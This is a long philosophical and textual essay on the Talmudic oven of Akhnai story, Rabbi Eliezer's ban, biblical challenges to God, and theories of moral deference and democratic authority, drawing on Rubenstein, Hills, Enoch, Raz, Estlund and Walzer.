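The Jerusalem Talmud tells the story in a discussion of bans, in the tractate Mo'ed Katan (3:1). Sefaria's *Achnai's Oven and "It is not in the heavens!"* prints the two versions together. In the Jerusalem version, the sages have already decided on the ban, and Akiva tells Eliezer so plainly. Eliezer then goes outside and orders the carob tree to uproot itself. The passage has not yet mentioned the oven, so his sign looks as much like a protest against the ban as an argument about the oven.

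The Jerusalem Talmud then asks whether Eliezer didn't know that the law follows the majority. It answers that he was offended only because the sages had burned, in front of him, food he had prepared in purity. In this account he does not object to majority rule, which makes it odd that he asked a tree to show whose view the law should follow.

The heavenly voice calls him "My son Eliezer", and Joshua replies that the law is not in heaven. But in this version God does not laugh, no wave threatens Gamaliel, and nobody dies. Eliezer last appears walking through the town, where a woman sweeping out her house throws the dirt on his head. He says that his colleagues seem to be befriending him today, and quotes a verse about God lifting the needy from the dunghill. His remark could be a bitter joke or a real hope.

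In *The Oven of Hakhinai*, Simon-Shoshan (2020) finds this version far more sympathetic to Eliezer and his worldview than the Babylonian one. Oren's *Argumentation and Its Limits* reports that Rubenstein compared the two and concluded that this version is also closer to the early tradition and that Babylonian editors deliberately reshaped the tale. The ram's horn is one clue to their editing, since people in Palestine would not have announced a death that way. Rubenstein also notes that the Babylonian Talmud uses the same Hebrew verb for the leaning walls and for "inclining" after a majority. The walls lean but do not fall, and in the same way the majority can prevail without silencing the minority.

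If Rubenstein is right about the editing, the editors who added God's laughter to the story probably also added Gamaliel's death, since the Jerusalem Talmud's version has neither. If so, they cannot have wanted readers to be simply pleased with the sages.

### The sages at the deathbed

Another tractate, Sanhedrin (68a), describes how the ban ended. In the translation in Bronfman Fellowship's *Epilogue to the Oven of Akhnai*, Eliezer falls ill, and Akiva and his colleagues visit him on a Friday. They wait in the next room while his son Hyrcanus tries to take off his father's phylacteries, the leather boxes that men wear for weekday prayer. Eliezer shouts at him, and Hyrcanus tells the visitors that his father has lost his mind. Eliezer retorts that his son and wife have lost theirs, because they are worrying about phylacteries, a minor matter, when they should be lighting the lamps and heating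 the food before the Sabbath makes both a capital offence. The sages conclude that his mind is sound, and they go in and sit four cubits away.

Eliezer asks his visitors why they have come, and they say to study Torah. He asks why they did not come before, and they say they had no time. Eliezer says he will be surprised if they die natural deaths, and when Akiva asks about his own, Eliezer answers that it will be harder than theirs. According to a commentary that the Dafyomi Advancement Forum summarises, Eliezer had once told Akiva that he would die by the sword, and Akiva's fate grew worse because he stopped attending his teacher after the ban. The Romans tortured Akiva to death with iron combs.

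Eliezer then laments what will die with him. He compares his arms to two Torah scrolls being rolled up. He says he took no more from his teachers than a dog laps from the sea, and his students took no more from him than a brush takes from a tube of paint. He knows three hundred laws about one kind of skin disease, and nobody ever asked him about them.

The visitors now ask him about purity, beginning with stuffed or wrapped leather objects, such as a ball and an amulet, and he answers. They then ask about a shoe that is still on the shoemaker's last and so may not yet count as finished. He says "pure" and dies. Joshua stands up and declares the ban lifted. After the Sabbath, Akiva meets the funeral procession on the road and beats himself until he bleeds. He says he has many coins and no money changer, meaning that he has questions and nobody left to answer them.

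The question about the shoe is much like the one about the oven, since both concern when a thing counts as a complete vessel. The sages had banned Eliezer over his answer to such a question, and at the end of his life they came to him for more answers. He never took back what he had said about the oven, but Joshua lifted the ban anyway. The Jerusalem Talmud's discussion of bans mentions a later vote to readmit a banned man once he changed his mind, and under that rule Eliezer would have remained banned. It also says that a court stones the coffin of anyone who dies under a ban, which may be why Joshua hurried.

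Eliezer is not especially gentle in this scene either. In Sefaria's *Pirke Avot*, a collection of the sages' ethical sayings, he teaches people to value a friend's honour as much as their own and not to be quick to anger. He also tells them to warm themselves at the fire of the wise but beware of the coals.

### The best case for Eliezer

Eliezer was at least as learned as his opponents. In a passage of the Mishnah that Sefaria quotes, his teacher, Yohanan ben Zakkai, calls him a plastered cistern that never loses a drop, and says that he would outweigh all the other sages of Israel on a scale. (In another version, it is a fellow student, Eleazar ben Arakh, who would outweigh them.) So the man who best remembered the tradition gave every argument he could about the oven, and heaven then confirmed that he was right. The Talmud records no answer from his colleagues to those arguments.

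Luban's first reading takes Eliezer's side, comparing him to Socrates, who wanted the truth, and Joshua to the sophists, who wanted to win. He later makes the more serious charge that the sages claim authority because they faithfully explain God's law, yet burn things as impure after heaven has declared them pure. They will also go on making others follow a ruling they know is wrong. This reminds Luban of the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who arrests the returned Christ and tells him he may not add to what he has already said.

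Feinstein could reply that the things became legally impure when the sages voted, so burning them was no lie. That may be so, but it does not explain why the sages burned them in front of Eliezer, in the Jerusalem Talmud's account, or why he had to be shunned.

A stronger reply is that having all the arguments proves less than it seems to. Oren discusses a page of the Talmud about Rabbi Meir, who had no equal in his generation. The law still does not follow him, because his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning. He would argue well that an impure thing was pure, and then do the reverse. The same page mentions a student at Yavneh who had 150 arguments for the purity of creeping animals, which the Torah explicitly calls impure. A judge who could not refute all 150 would still have been right to reject the conclusion. Eliezer's colleagues may have felt the same about his arguments,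 at least until the heavenly voice sided with him.

Luban also offers a reading in which Eliezer is the bully. His signs grow more threatening, from a tree to a stream to walls that would have fallen on his colleagues' heads. The voice then backs him without giving reasons. Luban quotes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that truth "carries within itself an element of coercion", since it leaves people nothing to debate. The charge of bullying is fair about the walls. But Eliezer had tried persuasion first, and the voice did not force anyone, as Joshua showed by refusing it.

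Scott Shapiro, whose objection Luban gives in a note, allows that Eliezer may have been right but accuses him of "excessive purism", the vice of people who insist on the correct course and will not lower themselves to act with others who are mistaken. Shapiro argues that a person can have reason to go along with a decision he knows is wrong, because refusing disrespects his fellow citizens. They are entitled to some control over their own lives, and fairness requires that they share that power equally.

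Suppose the sages had to choose a rule for settling disputes before anyone asked about the oven. Letting whoever is right prevail would have settled nothing, since both sides think they are right. Always following Eliezer might have produced better law, but his colleagues had not yet heard the heavenly voice, and they would have had no say in laws they had to live by. Majority rule gives everyone, including Eliezer, one vote, and it protects him when another scholar is certain but wrong. He could reasonably have accepted it, and the Jerusalem Talmud implies that he did.

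The heavenly voice weakens this reply, because once it had spoken nobody needed a vote to find out who was right. It does not weaken Shapiro's point about sharing power, which does not depend on doubt. But that point fits the study hall imperfectly, because the sages shared power equally only among themselves, and the householders and bakers who would have to smash their ovens had no vote.

Daniel Boyarin, according to Center for Modern Torah Leadership, also warns against reading Joshua's words as a defence of individual freedom. Eliezer is the one with an individual conviction, and it has to yield to the political authority of the majority. The Karaites, a Jewish movement dating to eighth-century Babylonia, rejected that authority and read the Torah without the rabbis' oral tradition. Luban quotes an opponent of the rabbis from 930 who, whenever people cited "Rabbi So-and-so" to him, replied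 that he too was "the learned So-and-so". Luban calls Eliezer a Karaite in effect, but this seems wrong, because Eliezer's teacher praised him for never losing a drop of what he had learned. Eliezer believed in the oral tradition and thought his colleagues had misjudged it.

In *Akhnai*, Greenwood (1997) treats Eliezer as a symbol of unchanging law and original intent. He looks to the story for lessons on how people who disagree deeply about ultimate values can form a single society. Such a society needs a way to settle disputes, but the losing side must also be able to remain part of it.

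Majority rule can oblige Eliezer to treat the oven as impure, but it does not by itself entitle his colleagues to ban him for still thinking it pure. In the dispute over the date of Yom Kippur, Gamaliel demanded that Joshua obey his ruling, but not that he change his opinion. The story in the Babylonian Talmud never says that Eliezer used such an oven after the vote or told anyone else to use one.

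Gamaliel defends himself by saying that disputes would otherwise multiply. Luban compares this with an argument by the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who likens government to a lifeboat. Soper says someone has to take charge, and even a passenger forced to row ought to obey as long as the commander acts in good faith. Luban doubts that a state is much like a lifeboat, or that the only choices are unconditional obedience and anarchy. The sages' history supports him, since the houses of Hillel and Shammai kept intermarrying despite their disputes.

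### Overruling him or humiliating him

The punishments in the Babylonian story follow the ban. The crops are unharmed when the sages vote on the oven, and the blight comes when Eliezer weeps at Akiva's news of the ban. Gamaliel, who was responsible for the ban, dies. Joshua, who told heaven not to intervene, lives to stand at Eliezer's deathbed, where he cancels the ban but says nothing about reversing the ruling.

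My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes Rubenstein drawing the same distinction. God accepts that the law is not in heaven and that the majority decides it, but accepts neither as an excuse for causing pain.

Luban finds one piece of evidence that God was punishing the ruling itself. In Deuteronomy 11, Moses warns that if the people disobey God's law, the rain will stop and the ground will yield nothing. Luban thinks the blight recalls this warning. In his reading, the sages diminished the Torah by overruling its correct meaning, so the people's food was diminished too. But the story ties the blight to Eliezer's tears, and it is hard to see why God would laugh at the ruling and then blight the crops to punish it.

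Some readers focus on God's laughter. In an essay that the Bronfman Fellowship reprints, Noam Zohar explains that for the philosopher David Hartman, the important thing is that God learns to enjoy his children's independence, as the parent of young adults does. Such a parent might still be angry with them for throwing a brother out of the house, as the sages did when they banned Rabbi Eliezer.

Oren thinks the story also criticises God. Unlike the voice that chose Hillel's house, the heavenly voice here does not end the quarrel, so God has failed to intervene effectively, and his laughter may be ironic. She suggests that the late editors, who loved argument and often left disputes open, had become anxious about what argument could do to people. This is a guess, since the editors left no account of themselves. God also did intervene over the oven, but the sages refused him. A fairer complaint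 is that he accepted his defeat so cheerfully and did nothing for Eliezer until much later.

If the story condemns the ban, Gamaliel's rescue at sea is the hardest part to explain. God spares him after hearing that the ban was for the good of Israel, but later lets him die for it. Luban turns to Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on "dirty hands", which argues that a political act can be exactly right in its results and still leave the person who did it guilty of a wrong. Walzer wants such a leader to be punished. Luban objects that punishment might deter leaders from doing what everyone needs them to do. He also notes that God leaves Gamaliel alone until Eliezer prays, which might teach a ruthless ruler to kill dissenters before they can complain.

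The dirty-hands reading assumes that the ban was necessary, but the only evidence for that in the story is Gamaliel's own claim. In a lecture on Eliezer, Elie Wiesel (1988) asked why the sages were so harsh when the Talmud upholds a minority's right to be heard. According to 92NY's summary, he answered that Joshua, normally a moderate man, saw that reliance on miracles threatened the rational study of the Torah. That is a reason to ignore the carob tree and perhaps the voice, but the sages had already ignored both before they voted on the ban.

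The sages' concession also makes the ban harder to justify. A court that believes a dissenter is wrong can at least say it is protecting people from his error. Eliezer's colleagues had heard heaven say he was right, so they could fault him only for refusing to give way. They could have kept their ruling on the oven, let him keep his seat in the study hall and continued to consult him on other questions, such as the purity of balls, amulets and shoes.

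## Whether the refusal extends from ritual law to morality

The sages voted on the oven and then on the ban. If Feinstein is right, the first vote made the oven impure for every purpose that concerns a judge. The vote on the ban can't have worked in the same way. Eliezer wept no matter how many of his colleagues had agreed to shun him, and more votes for the ban would only have added to the number of people wronging him.

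People may be able to settle whether an oven is pure by deciding it, but a vote cannot make cruelty right. So even if a community can defend rejecting a wiser party's verdict on the oven, the same defence may fail when that party says the community is treating someone wrongly.

### What a vote can settle

Jewish law does not separate ritual questions from moral ones, and some moral questions have no answer until someone decides them. Driving on the left is wrong only where everyone has agreed to drive on the right, and a household's fair share of a town's taxes depends partly on what the town has agreed to spend. The idea that a ruling makes the law could extend to cases like these, because somebody has to choose and more than one choice would be acceptable.

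Some cases involve both ritual law and morality. When the houses of Hillel and Shammai disagreed about which widows a man could marry, whether the children of such a marriage would be *mamzerim* depended on the answer. A court can perhaps create that status or abolish it, but it cannot decide whether the children will suffer from it. A court that causes such suffering for no good reason does wrong, even if it follows its procedure perfectly. Even the verse Jeremiah quotes to support majority rule is, in context, a warning against joining a crowd to do evil.

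The early rabbis seem to have thought that an act could be right or wrong before anyone ruled on it. In *Interview with Dov Weiss* (2016), Weiss, a scholar of rabbinic literature, describes Moshe Halbertal's reading of the legal commentaries of the second and third centuries. According to Halbertal, many sages knowingly used their own moral values to reinterpret biblical laws that troubled them. They assumed that God was perfectly just, and that human moral intuition, with help from other passages in the Torah, could discover what he meant by his laws. They softened harsh laws because they thought cruelty was already wrong and God could not have intended it.

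### Abraham and Moses object

In other Jewish texts, people tell God that he is about to do wrong. In Genesis 18, God says he will go down to see whether the people of Sodom are as wicked as the outcry against them suggests. Abraham asks, in Sefaria's translation, "Will You sweep away the innocent along with the guilty?" He says there might be fifty innocent people in the city, then asks, "Shall not the Judge of all the earth deal justly?" God agrees to spare Sodom for the sake of fifty, and Abraham bargains him down to ten. Jonathan Sacks, in Sefaria's *Challenging God*, calls this the first time a human being challenges God on a matter of justice.

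Abraham appeals to a standard of justice that he expects the judge of all the earth to share, so he is not claiming to know better than God what justice is. God may already have been applying that standard. *Shall not the Judge of the Earth Deal Justly?* (2002) cites the biblical scholar Meir Weiss, who points out that God judges Sodom as a whole by whether it has enough righteous people, but rescues Lot, his wife and his two daughters before destroying it. If Weiss is right, the innocent were never in danger, and Abraham was asking God to spare the guilty for the sake of the innocent.

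Moses goes further in Numbers Rabbah, a work of midrash, or rabbinic interpretation that often retells biblical stories with new dialogue. In the passage that hebrewbible.app translates (19:33), Moses wins three arguments, and each time God tells him, "You have taught Me." In one, he defends Israel's sin by arguing that God had addressed the Ten Commandments to "you" in the singular, so they might have bound only Moses. God promises to use the plural from then on.

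The other two arguments are about harm to innocent people. In one, Moses objects to punishing children for their parents' sins and names righteous men who had wicked fathers, including Abraham, whose father made idols. God gives way and promises to write the new rule in Moses' name. In the other, God orders a war on King Sihon, even if Sihon does not want to fight. Moses offers peace instead, and God makes it a law that Israel must offer terms before attacking a town. (Sihon refuses, and Israel defeats him.) In another version of the Sihon story, which Weiss quotes, Moses explains that he does not know who has sinned and who has not.

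In *Pious Irreverence* (2016), Weiss counts about 150 such challenges. He finds that the early rabbis, including Akiva, forbade people to criticise God because a perfect being cannot be in the wrong. Some later rabbis allowed it, though they usually attributed the criticism to a biblical hero. Others took a middle position that depended on whether the challenger was asking or accusing, and whether he spoke for himself or for someone else. The boldest examples come from a group of midrashic works that Weiss dates mostly to the sixth and seventh centuries. In these, he argues, God is good but not morally perfect, and so has something to learn.

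Weiss admits that no rabbi states this as a doctrine and that some of the stories may have been partly entertainment for synagogue crowds. There are also midrashim on the other side. *Speaking Truth to Power*, from JTS, a rabbinical seminary in New York, quotes one in which God praises the patriarchs because they never criticised his ways. JTS wonders whether the midrash's author meant this ironically, since he must have known that Abraham argued with God over Sodom.

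An essay in *Beyond the letter of the law*, a collection on diversity in halakhah, treats both Moses' arguments and the oven story as cases in which human interpretation overrides God's will and then becomes God's will. But Moses claims to be right, and God changes his mind after considering his reasons. Joshua claims only that the sages have the right to decide, and gives the heavenly voice no reason to think the oven impure. If Moses had argued like Joshua, he would have told God that punishing children was no longer for heaven to decide, and God could have gone on believing that it was just.

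Moses also never concedes that God is right about the children or about Sihon, and conceding would leave him nothing to object to. His example can encourage a community to speak up when it thinks a wiser adviser is mistaken, but it does not support refusing moral advice that the community believes is correct. Weiss adds that human moral intuition wins in these texts "when given the consent of God". The war on Sihon is a partial exception, because Moses disobeyed first and God consented afterwards.

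### Abraham obeys

Abraham argued with God to spare Sodom, but he does not argue four chapters later, when God tells him to sacrifice his son Isaac as a burnt offering. He builds an altar, binds Isaac and picks up the knife before an angel stops him. God then promises that all nations will bless themselves by Abraham's descendants, "because you have obeyed My command", in the translation in Sefaria's *The Abraham Bind*.

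In *Abraham's Shift from Protest (Genesis 18) to Silence (Genesis 22)*, Middleton (2021) says he has been struck for years by the contrast between Abraham's protest over Sodom and his silence at the binding of Isaac (the Akedah, in Hebrew), and he wrote a book about that silence. *Justice in Sodom before Loyalty in the Akedah* reads the two episodes together because they belong to the same weekly Torah portion, and treats Sodom as a test of Abraham's commitment to justice. The Forward's *Of Salvation* attributes the puzzle partly to a misunderstanding. It cites the biblical scholar Jon Levenson, who shows that some circles in ancient Israel accepted human sacrifice in extreme circumstances. Abraham may therefore have seen the command as a terrible loss but not a crime, and had no moral objection to suppress.

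In one midrash Abraham does suppress an objection. As Kabbalah Library's *I Do Swear* translates it, he tells God afterwards that he had an answer ready, that God had promised him descendants through Isaac and then told him to burn Isaac. He held it back, and in return he wants God to remember the binding when Isaac's descendants sin. The objection is strange because it accuses God of breaking a promise rather than of ordering the death of an innocent boy.

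In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant suggests that Abraham should have told the voice that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but not certain that the voice was God's. This is the argument from distrust again, and it is stronger here than in the study hall because people can be much surer that killing a child is wrong than that an oven with sand between its rings counts as a vessel. A command to kill a child is therefore good evidence that the speaker is not God.

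But Kant's answer depends on doubt that the speaker is God. If Abraham knows he is hearing God and accepts that God judges right and wrong better than he does, he has to decide whether to act on a moral judgment without seeing the reasons for it.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with moral deference, which means taking someone else's word on a moral question. Suppose you are wondering whether you may eat meat. Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony* that nobody would mind if you took a friend's word that animals can suffer. But it seems odd to take her word that eating them is wrong and think no more about it.

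Hills agrees that moral experts are hard to identify, but she doesn't think this explains the reluctance to defer to them, because you only need someone who is right about the question in front of you. And if widespread disagreement makes other people's moral judgment unreliable, it makes your own unreliable too. Her own explanation therefore has to work even when you know that your friend is right, so it is useful for a community that admits the source it refuses is right.

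She argues that being told the answer does not give you moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and can supply the reasons if told that it is wrong. They can also do this for new cases that are similar but not identical. People mostly acquire such abilities by practice, the way they learn to swim.

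Understanding helps people judge the next case correctly, and Hills thinks it also affects the moral worth of what they do now. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He may have good intentions, but she thinks his action lacks moral worth because he does not respond to the reasons that make it right. A good person will ask for advice and discuss a problem, but will seldom simply defer.

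In an earlier paper, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills wrote that normal adults have "strong reasons" not to defer to moral experts, though she allowed for exceptions. In 2013 she discussed the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even though he could not see why.

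Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, starts with the people a bad decision might harm. According to *Moral Deference*, a summary of the argument, he thinks everyone has a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If someone else is more likely to judge correctly, deferring to that person reduces the risk, so it can be admirable and even obligatory. Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and explains this by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. We want people to care about the particular things that make an act good or bad, such as someone's pain, but a person who defers may have only a general wish to do what is right.

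### A patient who cannot speak for herself

An invented case shows where Hills and Enoch differ. A woman with advanced dementia has pneumonia. A ventilator would probably give her a few more months, much of them in distress. Without it, she will die within days. She left no instructions and has no family. Her doctor and a specialist in end-of-life care agree on all these facts. The doctor thinks she should put the woman on the ventilator. The specialist thinks this would be wrong, and the doctor considers him the better judge of such questions.

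Suppose the specialist gets such questions right nine times in ten and the doctor seven times in ten, that their mistakes are independent, and that either answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand. The specialist is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. So when they disagree, the specialist is right in 27 cases out of 34, or about 79%. If the doctor follows her own view in these disagreements, she will wrong her patient about four times in five, so by Enoch's argument she should defer.

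Letting someone die who should have lived may be a worse mistake than prolonging a patient's suffering, though. On these figures, the doctor would have reason to use the ventilator if she thought a wrongful death was nearly four times as bad (27 divided by 7). But weighing a wrongful death against months of needless distress is itself a moral judgment, and the specialist may be better at that too.

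Hills would want the doctor to ask for the specialist's reasons. If she withholds the ventilator only because he said so, she won't be able to explain the decision to a nurse, or know what to do for the next patient, whose chances are slightly better. The specialist might tell her that the woman cannot understand what the tube is for and will experience it as an attack every day. The doctor might then realise that she had mistaken her own dislike of giving up for kindness. If she is persuaded, she will do what Enoch recommends, but for the reasons that make it right. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperation between speaker and listener can pass on moral understanding in a way that bare deference cannot.

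If the specialist explains himself and the doctor still cannot see his point, nothing in Hills's account shows that she should use the ventilator. Hills holds that people can understand or know only what is true. If the specialist is right, the ventilator is the wrong choice, so the doctor cannot understand why it is right, however long she thinks about it. Using it would also have no moral worth, since only right actions have moral worth. She would get some practice in thinking for herself, but the patient would be harmed.

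Hills comes close to accepting this. She compares moral judgment with drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to imitate him. Similarly, people who lack moral understanding should sometimes find someone who can tell them what to do, and do it.

Others who write about moral deference would probably give the doctor the same advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that although the value of understanding may make relying on testimony less than ideal, it does not show that people would do better to disregard reliable testimony. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) agrees that deference is less than ideal, but says people should perhaps almost always defer when they cannot easily find the answer themselves, since otherwise they are likely to do something wrong. Sreenivasen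 (2023) sees no flaw at all in accepting advice from someone who knows what you should do when you don't.

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects the kind of premise that Enoch relies on. She argues that people should do what morality actually requires, whatever their doubts, and that sincerely holding a false moral view does not excuse them. This view does not help the doctor, because if the specialist is right, morality requires her to withhold the ventilator. If she had already conceded that he was right, she could not even claim to be sincerely mistaken.

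### When other people pay for the mistake

In another version of the case, a hospital committee replaces the doctor and sets the policy for all such patients. It votes eleven to one for ventilators, and the eleven admit that the dissenter judges these questions better than they do.

Hills gives the committee a good reason to ask their colleague for an explanation, perhaps a better one than the doctor had. Its members have to apply the policy to patients they have not met and defend it to relatives. Hills's talk *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility* considered whether people who trust someone else's moral judgment can pass the blame, or the demand for a justification, on to that person. A man who asks why his mother died deserves more than being told that a colleague said the policy was right, but it would be worse to tell him that the colleague was right and the committee did the opposite.

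In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen defends a position between those of Hills and Enoch. He thinks there is a standing presumption against moral deference, but that other reasons can outweigh it and refusing to defer can be reckless. He also thinks how people keep a moral belief matters more than how they first get it. If a friend tells you where arctic foxes live, you can still cite her twenty years later, but it would be disappointing if her word were still your only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt them to extinction.

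On this view, the committee could follow the dissenter now and spend the next few months working out why he is right. Knutzen says that when a question is not urgent, people can suspend judgment and think first. Suspending judgment is harder for a committee with a policy in force, since patients will keep arriving while it thinks.

Enoch's argument is much weaker when the people who make a mistake are the ones who suffer for it. If the woman with pneumonia could speak for herself and refused the ventilator against wiser advice, most people would let her. A religious community that adopts an unnecessarily strict rule about its own ovens is in a similar position, at least if the owners of the ovens have agreed to follow the community's rules. But the committee's patients have made no such agreement, and its members can't excuse a policy they believe to be wrong by saying that they value thinking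 for themselves, because the patients will suffer for it.

Moses' offer to Sihon is awkward for Enoch's view. Moses did not know who was guilty, but God presumably did. If Moses had regarded God as the better judge, his ignorance would have been a reason to obey and attack. In the midrash, God turns out to be the one who needed teaching, but people who have conceded that their adviser is right cannot count on the same outcome.

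They could still defend what Moses did as a delay. Offering peace did little harm, and Israel could still fight the next day if Sihon refused, whereas nobody could have brought the innocent dead back to life. Similarly, the doctor can start the ventilator tonight, ask the specialist to explain himself again, and turn it off in the morning, though her patient would suffer through one bad night. This justifies a refusal for as long as asking might help and waiting does little harm. If the committee still refuses after that, it can no longer defend its policy as the better moral judgment, and can only say, as Joshua did, that the decision belongs to it.

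## Whether greater wisdom gives a right to decide

If wisdom alone gives the right to decide, the decision belongs to the wiser colleague the hospital committee overruled, and the committee is wrong to claim it. Plato thought that those who know best have a special claim to rule. Most modern philosophers of democracy reject his conclusion, but they disagree about where his argument goes wrong.

A decision can be legitimate without being right. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls a state's commands legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them, and authoritative if they create a duty to obey. If a parliament passes a foolish tax by a proper vote, proving that the tax is foolish does not show that anyone may refuse to pay it.

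### Orders that serve the people who follow them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that better judgment can create authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authorities earn obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

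Suppose a walker is lost in fog on a mountain, and a local guide tells her to turn left at the next pile of stones. She already had a reason to find the safe path, and following his instruction will probably be more reliable than guessing. According to Raz, that is normally enough for the instruction to bind her, even if she has promised him nothing. The instruction also replaces her own guess, so she isn't supposed to weigh the two against each other at every turn.

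In the ventilator case, the doctor is right 90% of the time if she always follows the specialist, but only 80% of the time if she overrules him in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements. Overruling him would improve her record only if she could tell which of his answers were wrong. Raz allows that people can sometimes spot a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning, such as a whole-number total for a column of whole numbers and one fraction.

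So far this resembles Enoch's case for moral deference, but Raz adds a second requirement, the independence condition. An authority binds people only in matters where it is better to act correctly than to decide for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses for people than they would choose themselves, but most people would still rather make the choice, even if they make it badly. Her skill therefore gives her no authority over whom they marry.

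The first requirement counts heavily against the sages. They already had reason to keep God's law, and a voice that knew the law would have helped them keep it. The voice only told them what the law required, but for people committed to keeping it, that has much the same effect as an order.

The sages would have to rely on Raz's independence condition, and Feinstein's account of judging could support them. If God wants judges to rule by their own honest understanding, then the law requires them to decide for themselves. But heaven presumably knows better than the sages what God wants. The condition also depends on how much deciding for oneself actually matters in the case at hand, so the sages can't satisfy it just by wanting to decide.

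On Raz's account, authority depends on whether a person would do better by obeying, so the same government can have authority over one person and not another. He gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be bound by the government's rules on drug safety. This reasoning has an odd consequence for Eliezer, since the majority's ruling might not bind him if he knew more about ovens than they did. His colleagues could answer that he also had a reason to keep a common practice with them, and that he would do this better by following the vote.

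Many critics argue that Raz leaves out the special bond a government needs with the people it rules. Raz considers whether consent or membership in a community might supply one. In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz (2010) objects that being able to play a role is not enough to have authority. For example, a diner who cooks better than the chef may not give orders in the kitchen. Hershovitz would start from roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and ask what justifies the practices they belong to.

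On this view, Eliezer's learning gives him no right to overrule a court. It is less clear that heaven is in the diner's position, because God gave the law.

### "What makes you boss?"

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of Estlund's view, sets out the usual argument for rule by experts, which is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or say that everyone knows them about equally well. Estlund thinks neither reply works, because most people believe that some laws are unjust, and most can name someone whose political judgment is much worse than their own.

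He instead rejects the last step, from knowing best to having a right to rule, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He would say to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund defended this in a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had suggested relying less on democracy because voters hold irrational beliefs about economics. Estlund replied that the principle behind rule by economists would also let Catholics rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. In a further post, *On Bosses*, he insisted that his question was a real one and sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that "Because I know best" is not one, whether it comes from economists, the Pope or his own mother.

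In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan wrote that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". This is a good objection to the view that numbers alone give a right to rule.

Estlund's own answer is that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He leaves open exactly which views qualify, but he excludes those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who want to subordinate another race, while including many that are simply wrong. An atheist may be mistaken about God and still have a reasonable objection to living under Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has what Estlund calls a "pipeline to God's will".

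Estlund thinks any claim that one group is politically wiser than the rest will meet reasonable objections. Some critics reply that reasonable people can object to democracy too, so no government would pass the test. He answers that majority rule needs less justification than rule by experts. A majority does rule over a minority, but people who lose one vote may win the next, whereas rule by experts formally and permanently puts some people under others.

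He also wants government to make good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a country could flip a coin and save the expense of elections. He compares democracy to a jury. Evidence, cross-examination and discussion give a jury some tendency to reach true verdicts, and this tendency makes its verdict binding even when it is wrong. A jailer may not free a prisoner because he disagrees with the jury, and a neighbour may not punish a man the jury has acquitted.

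Estlund's main argument barely applies to the sages in the study hall. It protects people who reasonably doubt that the Pope knows God's will, but Joshua and his colleagues do not doubt that God knows his own law. A householder who never heard the heavenly voice could still doubt it and object to living by it. The sages can't object on that ground, because they heard the voice themselves.

The comparison with a jury helps them more, because it explains how a wrong ruling on the oven could bind its owner. But a jury's verdict is binding partly because the jurors try to find the truth. If twelve jurors convict a man they all know is innocent, their verdict loses that basis for its authority.

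The sages could say that they were excluding evidence their rules did not allow, as juries sometimes must. A juror may have to ignore a confession that the police beat out of a suspect, even if she believes it. But such rules usually protect the accused, and few people would defend one that made jurors ignore conclusive proof of innocence. Nahmanides' example of the innocent man comes close to such a case.

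### A people's right to be wrong

In *Philosophy and Democracy*, Michael Walzer (1981) accepts for the sake of argument that philosophers can discover objective truths about politics, and asks what follows for a democracy. He says the people's claim to rule rests on who they are rather than what they know. They have to live under the law, and if it is to bind them as free men and women, they must also make it. Walzer takes this idea from Rousseau and says he will explore its consequences without defending it.

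One consequence is that the people have "a right to act wrongly" on some matters. They may choose an unjust income tax for themselves, but may not redistribute the income of a neighbouring country. A philosopher may tell them the tax is unjust, but if he is a democrat, he must also agree that the state should carry out their decision until he persuades them to change it.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim thought this position contradicts itself. A citizen studies two policies, A and B, and concludes that the state ought to adopt A. The majority chooses B. As a democrat she now thinks the state ought to adopt B, but she hasn't changed her mind about A, so she thinks it ought to adopt both.

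Walzer removes the contradiction by changing her first conclusion to the claim that A is the policy the people ought to choose. If they choose B, she can consistently think that they chose badly and that the state ought to adopt B. He imagines two buttons on her desk, one for each policy. Being right about A does not entitle her to press its button, because the decision belongs to the people.

This gives Joshua a better argument than Estlund's does. Heaven can be right about the oven, and the sages can know it, without heaven having the right to decide. In another essay Walzer makes the same point about juries, saying that a verdict gets its authority from the system rather than from its truth. Even disinterested, unanimous jurors make mistakes.

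Walzer retells the story of the oven in his lectures on *Interpretation and Social Criticism*. He makes it a story about moral argument, in which Joshua tells the walls to stay out of a dispute over "the moral law". He takes "not in heaven" to mean that there is only a shared tradition and people arguing about it, and that no outside proof can end the argument. He says Joshua was "exactly right" about the procedure.

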